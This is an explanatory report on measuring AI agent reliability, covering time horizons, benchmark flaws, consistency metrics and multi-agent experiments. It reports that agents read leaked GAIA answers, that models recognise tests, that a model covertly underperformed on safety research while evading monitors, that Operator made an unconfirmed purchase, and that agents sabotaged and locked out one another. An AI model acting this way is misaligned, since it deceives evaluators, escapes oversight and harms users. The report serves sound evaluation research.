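For p = 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and t = h, which is the 50% time horizon. For p = 0.8, the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is shorter. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is 3 hours. Its 99% horizon is about 7 minutes, and its 99.9% horizon is 43 seconds.

Those last two figures only illustrate the formula. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the ones it publishes, but the reliability levels most relevant to safety-critical work remain unmeasured.

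A time horizon of 12 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work unsupervised. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would usually need less time, so a 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for a day and a half.

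### How uncertain the horizons are

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the benchmark, which left few very long ones for it to fail, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long ones. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

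METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. METR's January estimate for the whole period since 2019 was about 196 days, or six and a half months, so progress has sped up considerably.

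The rate of growth seems to be more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out.

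Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so doubling the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

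### A hundred steps at 99%

There is a simple argument for why long tasks should be hard. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, if its errors are independent and if it never repairs one, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, errors are independent, and any error causes the whole task to fail. It would complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps. On these assumptions, an agent that performs very well in a short demonstration can be too unreliable for long tasks.

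Real agents differ from this because they can correct mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues tested models as support staff in a simulated shop for computer parts, whose database stored one brand as "VortexLabs". Several models searched for "Vortex Labs", got an empty result and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the graphics cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched by product name instead. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step fixes nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

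Outside checks can improve agents' plans. Albayaydh and colleagues describe TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips that must meet many requirements at once, where GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and adding formal checkers raised it to about 65% in the best setup. But a travel plan is easy to correct before anyone acts on it, and later checks help much less with actions that can't be undone.

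Agents can also do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts, because one error makes others more likely. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were embedded in a longer history of earlier interactions. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, although the information they needed was still available.

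Failures also depend heavily on the task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

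If an agent always fails on a task, running it again or asking a second copy to check the work will do little to make it safer. But if the failures belong to a recognisable kind of task, the operator can exclude that kind from the agent's operating domain. If the errors were purely random, neither the operator nor the agent would know which cases to hand to a person.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

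The discussion so far assumes that the benchmark marks answers correctly. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. If the errors made the right outcome count as a failure in all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%. If some made a wrong outcome count as a success, an agent could gain marks by breaking the airline's rules.

People can fix a benchmark by reviewing its tasks and removing or correcting the faulty ones. When Princeton researchers reran their tests on a checked set of tasks, safety and predictability scores improved for almost every model. The researchers had previously counted some of the benchmark's errors as agent failures.

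Checking every task by hand is slow, so researchers have also looked for statistical shortcuts. Stanford HAI describes a method that flags questions with odd patterns of answers across many models, so that experts can review them. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. Stanford HAI also reports that between 2% and 42% of the questions in nine widely used tests are invalid, though I'd be careful with that range.

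The accompanying chart labels the figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious ones. If that is the meaning here, the share in a whole test would be lower.

GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could reach the correct answers. Princeton's researchers audited their own scaffold and found that each task's answer was stored in a file alongside the question. The scaffold passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the folder and read the answer. In many cases, the agent also went to websites that host copies of the GAIA answers. The researchers removed the answers from the files and blocked the common online copies.

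The same audit also found faults that had lowered agents' scores. For instance, a missing software component caused them to fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. An unaudited score can therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without reading what the agent did. METR uses both programs and people to check its runs for signs of cheating, and it keeps some tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for errors.

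### The work that benchmarks leave out

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with official descriptions of 1,016 American occupations. They used a language model to match a sample of the benchmark tasks to the work activities in those descriptions. According to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, the sample had 8,622 examples for computing and mathematical jobs, which employ 5.2 million people, and 676 for management, which employs 11 million. Computing had about 27 times as many examples per worker as management.

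Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of work activities, and the broadest single one covered 47.8%. These percentages count only work done on a computer, so they exclude physical tasks such as turning a patient or inspecting a pump. An activity counts as covered if any benchmark example matches it, however easy the example.

One fix is to build broader tests. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. But the exam has only about two tasks per sub-industry, far too few to tell whether an agent is good at any one of them. Fields with particular hazards need their own tests, such as clinical benchmarks and simulators of chemical plants and power grids.

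Benchmarks also favour work that a program can mark. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

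Company records also suggest a large gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons projected from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived them from a general capability index, so they aren't METR measurements, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The best remedy for buyers is to test the agent on a sample of their own past cases, including the messy ones, as Epoch did.

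### Recognising the test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A language model may also recognise a test, without being programmed to. In Princeton's audit, the researchers found an obvious clue in GAIA, where the location of the attached files included the benchmark's name, and they removed the name.

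Other clues that a task is a test are harder to remove, such as a customer who is slightly too tidy or a company that has no history. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes test recognition among the tendencies that now pose a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It calls for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. Such evaluations are still a research goal. For now, testers can make tests more realistic and compare the results with behaviour in monitored real use. If an agent asks for confirmation every time in the test but only half the time at work, the test result is not a safe basis for giving it more autonomy.

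An agent's performance can also depend on how a task is described. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the drop. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about some of the research, but didn't find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

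A benchmark that describes each task in only one way can't detect this. Evaluators can test for it by repeating OpenAI's comparison, giving the agent the same job under several descriptions and checking whether the quality of its work changes. A hospital's test should include the descriptions its staff will use, since an agent might do better work when told to "sort these records" than when told to "choose which patients lose their appointments".

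### Joint tests by government institutes

Government testers have run into many of the same difficulties. In July 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the results of its third joint testing exercise, which concerned agents. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. One group of tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cyberattacks. The institutes used tasks from public benchmarks and focused more on how to test agents than on which model did best.

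Testers learned that they need to read the steps an agent took as well as check the final result. An agent can fail to complete a fraudulent purchase because it refused, or because it tried and got the payment form wrong. The final state is the same in both cases, but only the refusal is evidence of safety. Test settings, such as how many attempts an agent gets and how much text it may produce, also affect the results, so institutes that want to compare their findings have to agree on these settings or at least publish them. When a language model grades the agent, people need to check a sample of its decisions, particularly if the agent is working in a language other than English.

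## Princeton's tests of whether agents behave reliably

Two agents with the same benchmark score can need very different supervision. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a hospital's booking tasks. The first fails on the same fifth of the tasks every time, while the second has an 80% chance of completing each task. Staff can take over the tasks the first agent fails if they are of a recognisable kind, but they can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

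Rabanser and colleagues built a set of measures that can tell such agents apart. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process industries judge whether equipment is dependable, and found four concerns common to all of them: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they fixed the list before running any experiments so that their expectations about the results couldn't influence it.

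### Consistency

A reactor's protection system has to respond the same way every time conditions call for a shutdown. Agents built on language models often give different results on the same task. In 2024, for instance, ten journalists asked New York City's chatbot for businesses the same question and got different answers, all wrong.

To measure outcome consistency, testers run a task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, p. The variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

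1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and its consistency on that task is 0.6², or 0.36. The agent's final score is the average over all tasks.

This formula does not measure how well the agent performs. An agent scores 1 whether it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.36 whether it succeeds in one of the five or four.

Three more metrics measure whether the agent took the same types of action in each run, took them in the same order, and used similar amounts of time, computation and money. Order can matter even when every run succeeds. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps can leave the customer charged for something the shop doesn't have.

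Behaviour that varies between runs can also be a sign of errors. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested six models on 19 tasks, repeating the tasks for a total of 1,140 runs. Where the pattern of tool use was stable between runs, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% where it wasn't. Differences in the inputs that the models gave each tool had no significant effect. An operator could therefore use unstable tool use as a warning without knowing the right answers, although 19 tasks is a small sample for a general rule.

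### One success in five, or five in five

Two other measures of repeated runs are common. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes them as an upper and a lower bound on performance over repeated attempts, and credits τ-bench with introducing pass^k. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then for five runs

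pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)^5

pass^5 = p^5

The erratic agent, with p = 0.8, has a pass@5 above 99.9% and a pass^5 of about 33%. The steady agent scores 80% on both measures, because repeating a task never changes its result. The gap between the two measures therefore shows how much the outcome depends on chance.

Pass@5 is the right measure when someone can pick out the successful attempt, as a programmer with a test suite often can. Agents are poor at doing this themselves. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which making several attempts didn't reliably improve results, partly because the agent couldn't identify which attempt had worked. An agent that orders drugs for five patients has to get all five orders right, so pass^5 is closer to what matters in safety-critical work. It is also demanding, since a pass^5 of 99% requires each run to succeed 99.8% of the time.

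### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is the agent's success rate after a change in conditions divided by its success rate before, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues test agents with faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions, so this part of the study is direct evidence on flexibility. These changes imitate ordinary variation and breakdowns, so the scores don't cover deliberate attacks.

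Predictability concerns whether the agent can recognise its own failures. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the agent's success rate on average. An agent that rates ten answers at 90 but gets only six right is badly overconfident. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that rates every task at 70 and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which cases to send to a person.

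A third predictability metric, the Brier score, combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that a higher score is better.

They use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how bad the violations are. One of their examples is OpenAI's Operator, an agent that a journalist asked to find cheap eggs. It spent $31.43 on a grocery order without asking for confirmation, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying. The safety score is

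safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide rare disasters.

### Fifteen models and two benchmarks

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest from OpenAI and Anthropic are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. Each model attempted GAIA's 165 research questions and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that remained after a check for errors.

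According to the paper, each agent did every task five times. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how models pick words, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They note that this may overstate the agents' reliability, since some agents work best with a little randomness.

Another model, GPT-4o, wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls". For the format test, the researchers changed details that shouldn't matter, such as writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming the fields in a database's reply.

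They also injected faults, mostly timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls, but the agent sees few of them. In the paper's outline of the code, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. About one fault in ten survives all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so roughly 2% of calls return an error to the agent. On a task with ten calls, the agent would have about a one-in-five chance of getting at least one error.

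### Results on GAIA

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their success rate when tools failed. The agents encountered few errors, so this is weak evidence that they could cope with an hour-long hospital network outage. Changed formats also did little damage, and every agent scored 0.91 or above.

Agents had more trouble with rewording. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and six agents lost more than a fifth of their successes when questions were reworded. One of the six, at 0.77, was the agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost very little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading rarely changes much of what it does, whereas on GAIA it can lead to a completely different web search. If that is right, tests in tightly structured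 systems will overstate how flexible agents are in open-ended work.

Discrimination was even worse. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79.2% of the questions correctly, but its discrimination score was 0.57, not much better than guessing. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, answered only 12.9% correctly but scored 0.73. Any plan in which an agent handles routine cases and passes doubtful ones to a person depends on good discrimination, and newer models have not clearly improved at it on GAIA.

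### Results on τ-bench

The table compares three of the models, using figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
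| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tolerance of tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Runs without a rule violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The paper describes five runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 130 in total, but these figures seem to come from three runs of each, or 78. All three models' success rates match a whole number of successes out of 78, and none matches a whole number out of 130. For example, 79.5% is 62 out of 78.

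Differences between the models can therefore amount to only one or two tasks. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for outcome consistency and any other task scores 1. The averages imply that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five, an improvement of two tasks over two years.

Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 of its 78 runs, GPT-5.2 in four and GPT-5.5 in five. The fall from Claude 3 Haiku to the newer models is much too large to be noise, but there is no sign of progress between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the study.

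Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's five violations averaged 0.6, which is above medium, and Claude 3 Haiku's averaged 0.7. The rules concern airline bookings, so even a severe violation means something like a wrong refund. Still, violations have become much rarer but not much less severe, and in safety-critical work the severity of the remaining ones could matter more than their number.

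GPT-4o also decided what counted as a violation and how severe it was. It is older than most of the models it was judging, and a score as precise as 0.936 depends on its reading of five transcripts. One criticism posted on PREreview, a site where researchers review preprints, is that the study doesn't establish how reliable GPT-4o is as a judge. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose human checks as future work.

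### Did reliability improve only a little?

The paper's main finding is that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. Overall reliability scores in Princeton's tracker, which average the two benchmarks, range from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87 for the best agent, a rise of about a quarter, while the success rate rose from 16.7% to 74.6%.

The same scores can also support a more optimistic reading, in which reliability improved almost as fast as accuracy. Between the same two agents, the shortfall from a perfect reliability score fell by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate fell by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%. Both comparisons are between a small, old model and the best recent one, so they mix the effects of time and size.

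I don't think the overall score can settle the matter. The published figures show that it is a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness was 0.92 for even the weakest agent, so a third of the score had little room to rise. Predictability is the Brier-based score, which depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier-based score equal to its success rate, so it looks more predictable whenever it succeeds more often. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between 0.69 and 0.87.

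Outcome consistency, which most people would probably consider the core of reliability, makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The PREreview reviewer also objects to the equal weights, arguing that a bank should care far more about violations than about uneven computing costs. The reviewer adds that if some metrics rise and fall together, the average counts the same property twice.

The separate metrics are more informative. Calibration and rule-following have improved a great deal on τ-bench. Outcome consistency has barely moved, partly because of how it is calculated. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 20.5% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 79.5%, and an agent with either success rate on every task would get the same consistency score. Reliability has improved a lot in the sense a user would notice, which is how many tasks the agent gets right every time. The published averages imply that Claude 3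 Haiku succeeded in all three runs on at most three of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on at least 18.

The headline finding is more convincing for GAIA. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency there is only 0.60, and Claude 3 Haiku gets 0.84 mainly because it fails nearly every task. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The scores don't quite support this for GPT-5.5. Princeton's *Agent* page gives it 0.79, and GPT-5.2 appears to have 0.72 in its basic setting, so Princeton may be comparing it with the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons for longer.

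### The corrected metric and the single scaffold

The consistency scores in the first version of the study were wrong. The original formula used a version of the variance meant for estimating a larger population from a small sample. This value was too large, so any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software set to zero. For example, four successes in five attempts scored 0 instead of 0.36. Several readers spotted the mistake independently, and the final version corrects it.

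The old scores are still usable as the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed, because every mixed task scored 0 and every other task scored 1. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, as it stood in March 2026, lists scores from 0.31 to 0.77, so the agents had the same result in all five runs on between 8 and 20 of the 26 tasks. I find this share easier to interpret than the corrected score. With few runs, the corrected score can also overstate consistency. A task that an agent is equally likely to pass or fail should score 0, but with three runs it scores 0.33 on average because the results sometimes agree by chance.

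The correction hardly changes the overall scores because outcome consistency has so little weight. It matters more to anyone quoting the 30% to 75% range from the researchers' post, which was published before the correction.

A bigger limitation is that the study uses only one scaffold per benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other scaffolds could produce different reliability profiles, and plan to test commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex. The PREreview reviewer notes that companies make agents reliable in practice mainly through retries, fallback procedures and points where a person must give approval, all of which the study holds fixed. Its scores are therefore best read as describing a model in a fairly basic setup. A company may do better, though Albayaydh and colleagues found across 27 papers that adding scaffolding doesn't always help.

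Researchers have also started to test consistency in medicine, where it matters more than in airline bookings. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) evaluates clinical agents over repeated runs.

### Would a more capable model make this redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is enough only when an agent never fails, because it is then also perfectly consistent, and that current agents are far from that point. When two agents do fail, they can be equally accurate even though one is steady and the other erratic. In their post, the researchers estimate that an agent acting alone in high-stakes work would need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that rate.

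According to the post, a straight line through the early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The researchers reject that projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If each tenfold cut in the shortfall is about equally hard, the drop from 0.31 to 0.13 in two years is less than two-fifths of one such cut, and reaching 0.99 at that pace would take about six more years. That is only a rough guide, since the score is an index and 0.99 wouldn't mean one failure in a hundred.

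Their strongest point is that more accurate models don't automatically get better at discrimination. Newer evidence on consistency is less favourable to them, because greater capability did bring consistency in at least one kind of work, finding the root cause of faults. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on this work, running each case three times with a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol. With Luna, 32% to 36% of cases were solved in some runs but not in others. With Sol, this fell to 7% or 8%. The share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so nearly all the benefit of the stronger model came from solving the same cases every time.

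Other tests still show large gaps. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tested 18 models on office tasks in seven business fields. The best, GPT-5.5, had a pass^5 of 52%. If every task were equally hard, a model that succeeded in about 88% of single runs would get that score. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that agents need more work. It also keeps its test cases private.

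Princeton hasn't published results for any model newer than those of spring 2026, which leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The most recent broad test of repeated runs is *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), which covers 18 language models. It has 136 families of four slightly different prompts, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four runs of each. The leading models nearly always succeed at least once, but small differences in their single-run scores become large gaps when every run must be correct. Small error rates add up over a family's 16 runs, as they do over the steps of a long task. If errors were independent, a model with a 1% error rate per run would fail about 15% of families.

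About half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right. Repeating a test a few times before deployment would expose many of the unstable cases. The prompts that always fail are harder to notice without an answer key because the model's results on them look consistent.

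## Experiments with teams of agents

When a single agent is too slow or makes too many mistakes, developers often add more agents, which can divide the work or check one another. One meaning of scalability is whether adding agents improves the results. The evidence so far suggests that this depends mostly on whether the job splits into separate parts and whether anything reliably catches mistakes.

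### Five ways to organise the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message one another.

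The 2026 revision of the paper covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, agent organisation and benchmark. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent could use alone. This isolates the effect of organisation, but it is a strict test of teams, because a buyer who adds agents normally adds computing power too.

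| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (technical jobs) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in a video game) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

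In the finance tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while a second went through company filings and a third assessed operations. Centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

In PlanCraft, agents must make an object in the game Minecraft, and each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work. Teams of independent agents did worst, succeeding 17% of the time.

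Across all six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, so adding agents did not help overall. Some clinical work may divide as neatly as the finance tasks, as Microsoft hopes with its panel of diagnostic roles. But giving a drug, watching the response and adjusting the dose have to happen in order, like the steps in PlanCraft.

Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents fails both of their stricter checks. The term that passes both shows only that systems do better on tasks where single agents already do well. The rule held for 94% of the model and benchmark pairs on the two software benchmarks, although those had only 20 tasks per combination. If the rule is right, the case for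 teams gets weaker as single agents improve.

### How errors spread

In the same experiments, errors grew relative to a single agent by 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised ones, 5.1-fold in hybrid ones and 4.4-fold in centralised ones.

These figures are estimates of the extra computing work that errors cause, based on the text the agents produce. They don't mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agents already failed on 53% of tasks. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams produce only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many wrong results as single agents. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and very close to 1 for the other three types of team.

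A safety assessment should use the figures for wrong results. On that measure, independent teams did worse than one agent. Teams with an orchestrator or a debate avoided this problem but weren't clearly better than one agent. The independent teams were at a disadvantage because nothing compared their agents' answers. A hospital that ran three agents and took the majority answer would have that check.

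Centralised teams were less likely than single agents to leave out facts they had already established, an error that matters in medicine. Single agents made this error at rates of 16% to 25%, and an orchestrator cut the rate to 8%. Hybrid teams had the most complicated communication rules and the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%.

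### Why teams fail

An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025), classified the causes of failure in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Experts identified 14 kinds of failure by studying 150 runs, and a language model then labelled the full set.

Problems in the system's design, such as agents disobeying the task specification or repeating finished steps, made up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% were coordination failures, where an agent ignored what another had told it or didn't ask for clarification. The remaining 23.5% came from poor checking of the result. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the failure rates are out of date. They also don't show whether a single agent would have done better, a comparison that Kim and colleagues added.

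The categories have lasted better than the rates, and researchers were still using and revising them in 2026. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to teams that make forecasts. In one case, agents that criticised one another's views abandoned a correct minority view. In another, the later agents in a chain didn't check whether the earlier ones had found real evidence, and the chain ended in a confident forecast. A third failure, agents drifting towards a compromise, didn't fit any category cleanly.

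*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the scheme to agents that serve different parties and keep their own information private, as a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent would. These agents have no shared conversation to lose, so some of the earlier failures no longer occur, but there are new ones, such as an agent never finding out that another has the ability it needs.

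It is risky to approve a team of agents by testing its members one at a time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. It identifies three places for checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the standard for the finished work.

### Newer models and larger teams

Kim and colleagues used models no newer than 2025 and mostly tested small teams. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger experiments with newer models. In one, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of work that the agents merged fell steeply as teams grew. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents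 both worked in the same files and merged most of their changes. Every team produced a bad game, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

A second experiment is closer to clinical work. Anthropic split the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while those known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If only one agent on a hospital's team has read a letter about a patient's pacemaker, it has to mention the letter and the others have to take it seriously.

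Conflicting instructions caused worse trouble. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents took one another's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, for example by disabling accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest. A plant that told one agent to save energy and another to raise output should test whether they sabotage each other before connecting either to machinery.

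Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents competing for limited computing capacity all flooded the queue with requests, and 117 of 2.4 million were accepted. This tendency weakens the case for a majority vote, since three copies may all miss the same problem. It also matters where agents work on separate cases and never communicate, as in a growing fleet of driverless cars, because one flaw can affect every copy.

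Larger teams did well when the work could be divided. Anthropic had a team of 45 agents search 15 open-source programs for security flaws. The agents shared a forum, and an AI arbiter ruled on their findings. The team found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents assigned to fixed sections of code. But it used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the sections the other agents had searched. Inside those sections, the cost per flaw was similar. The team also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the other agents found.

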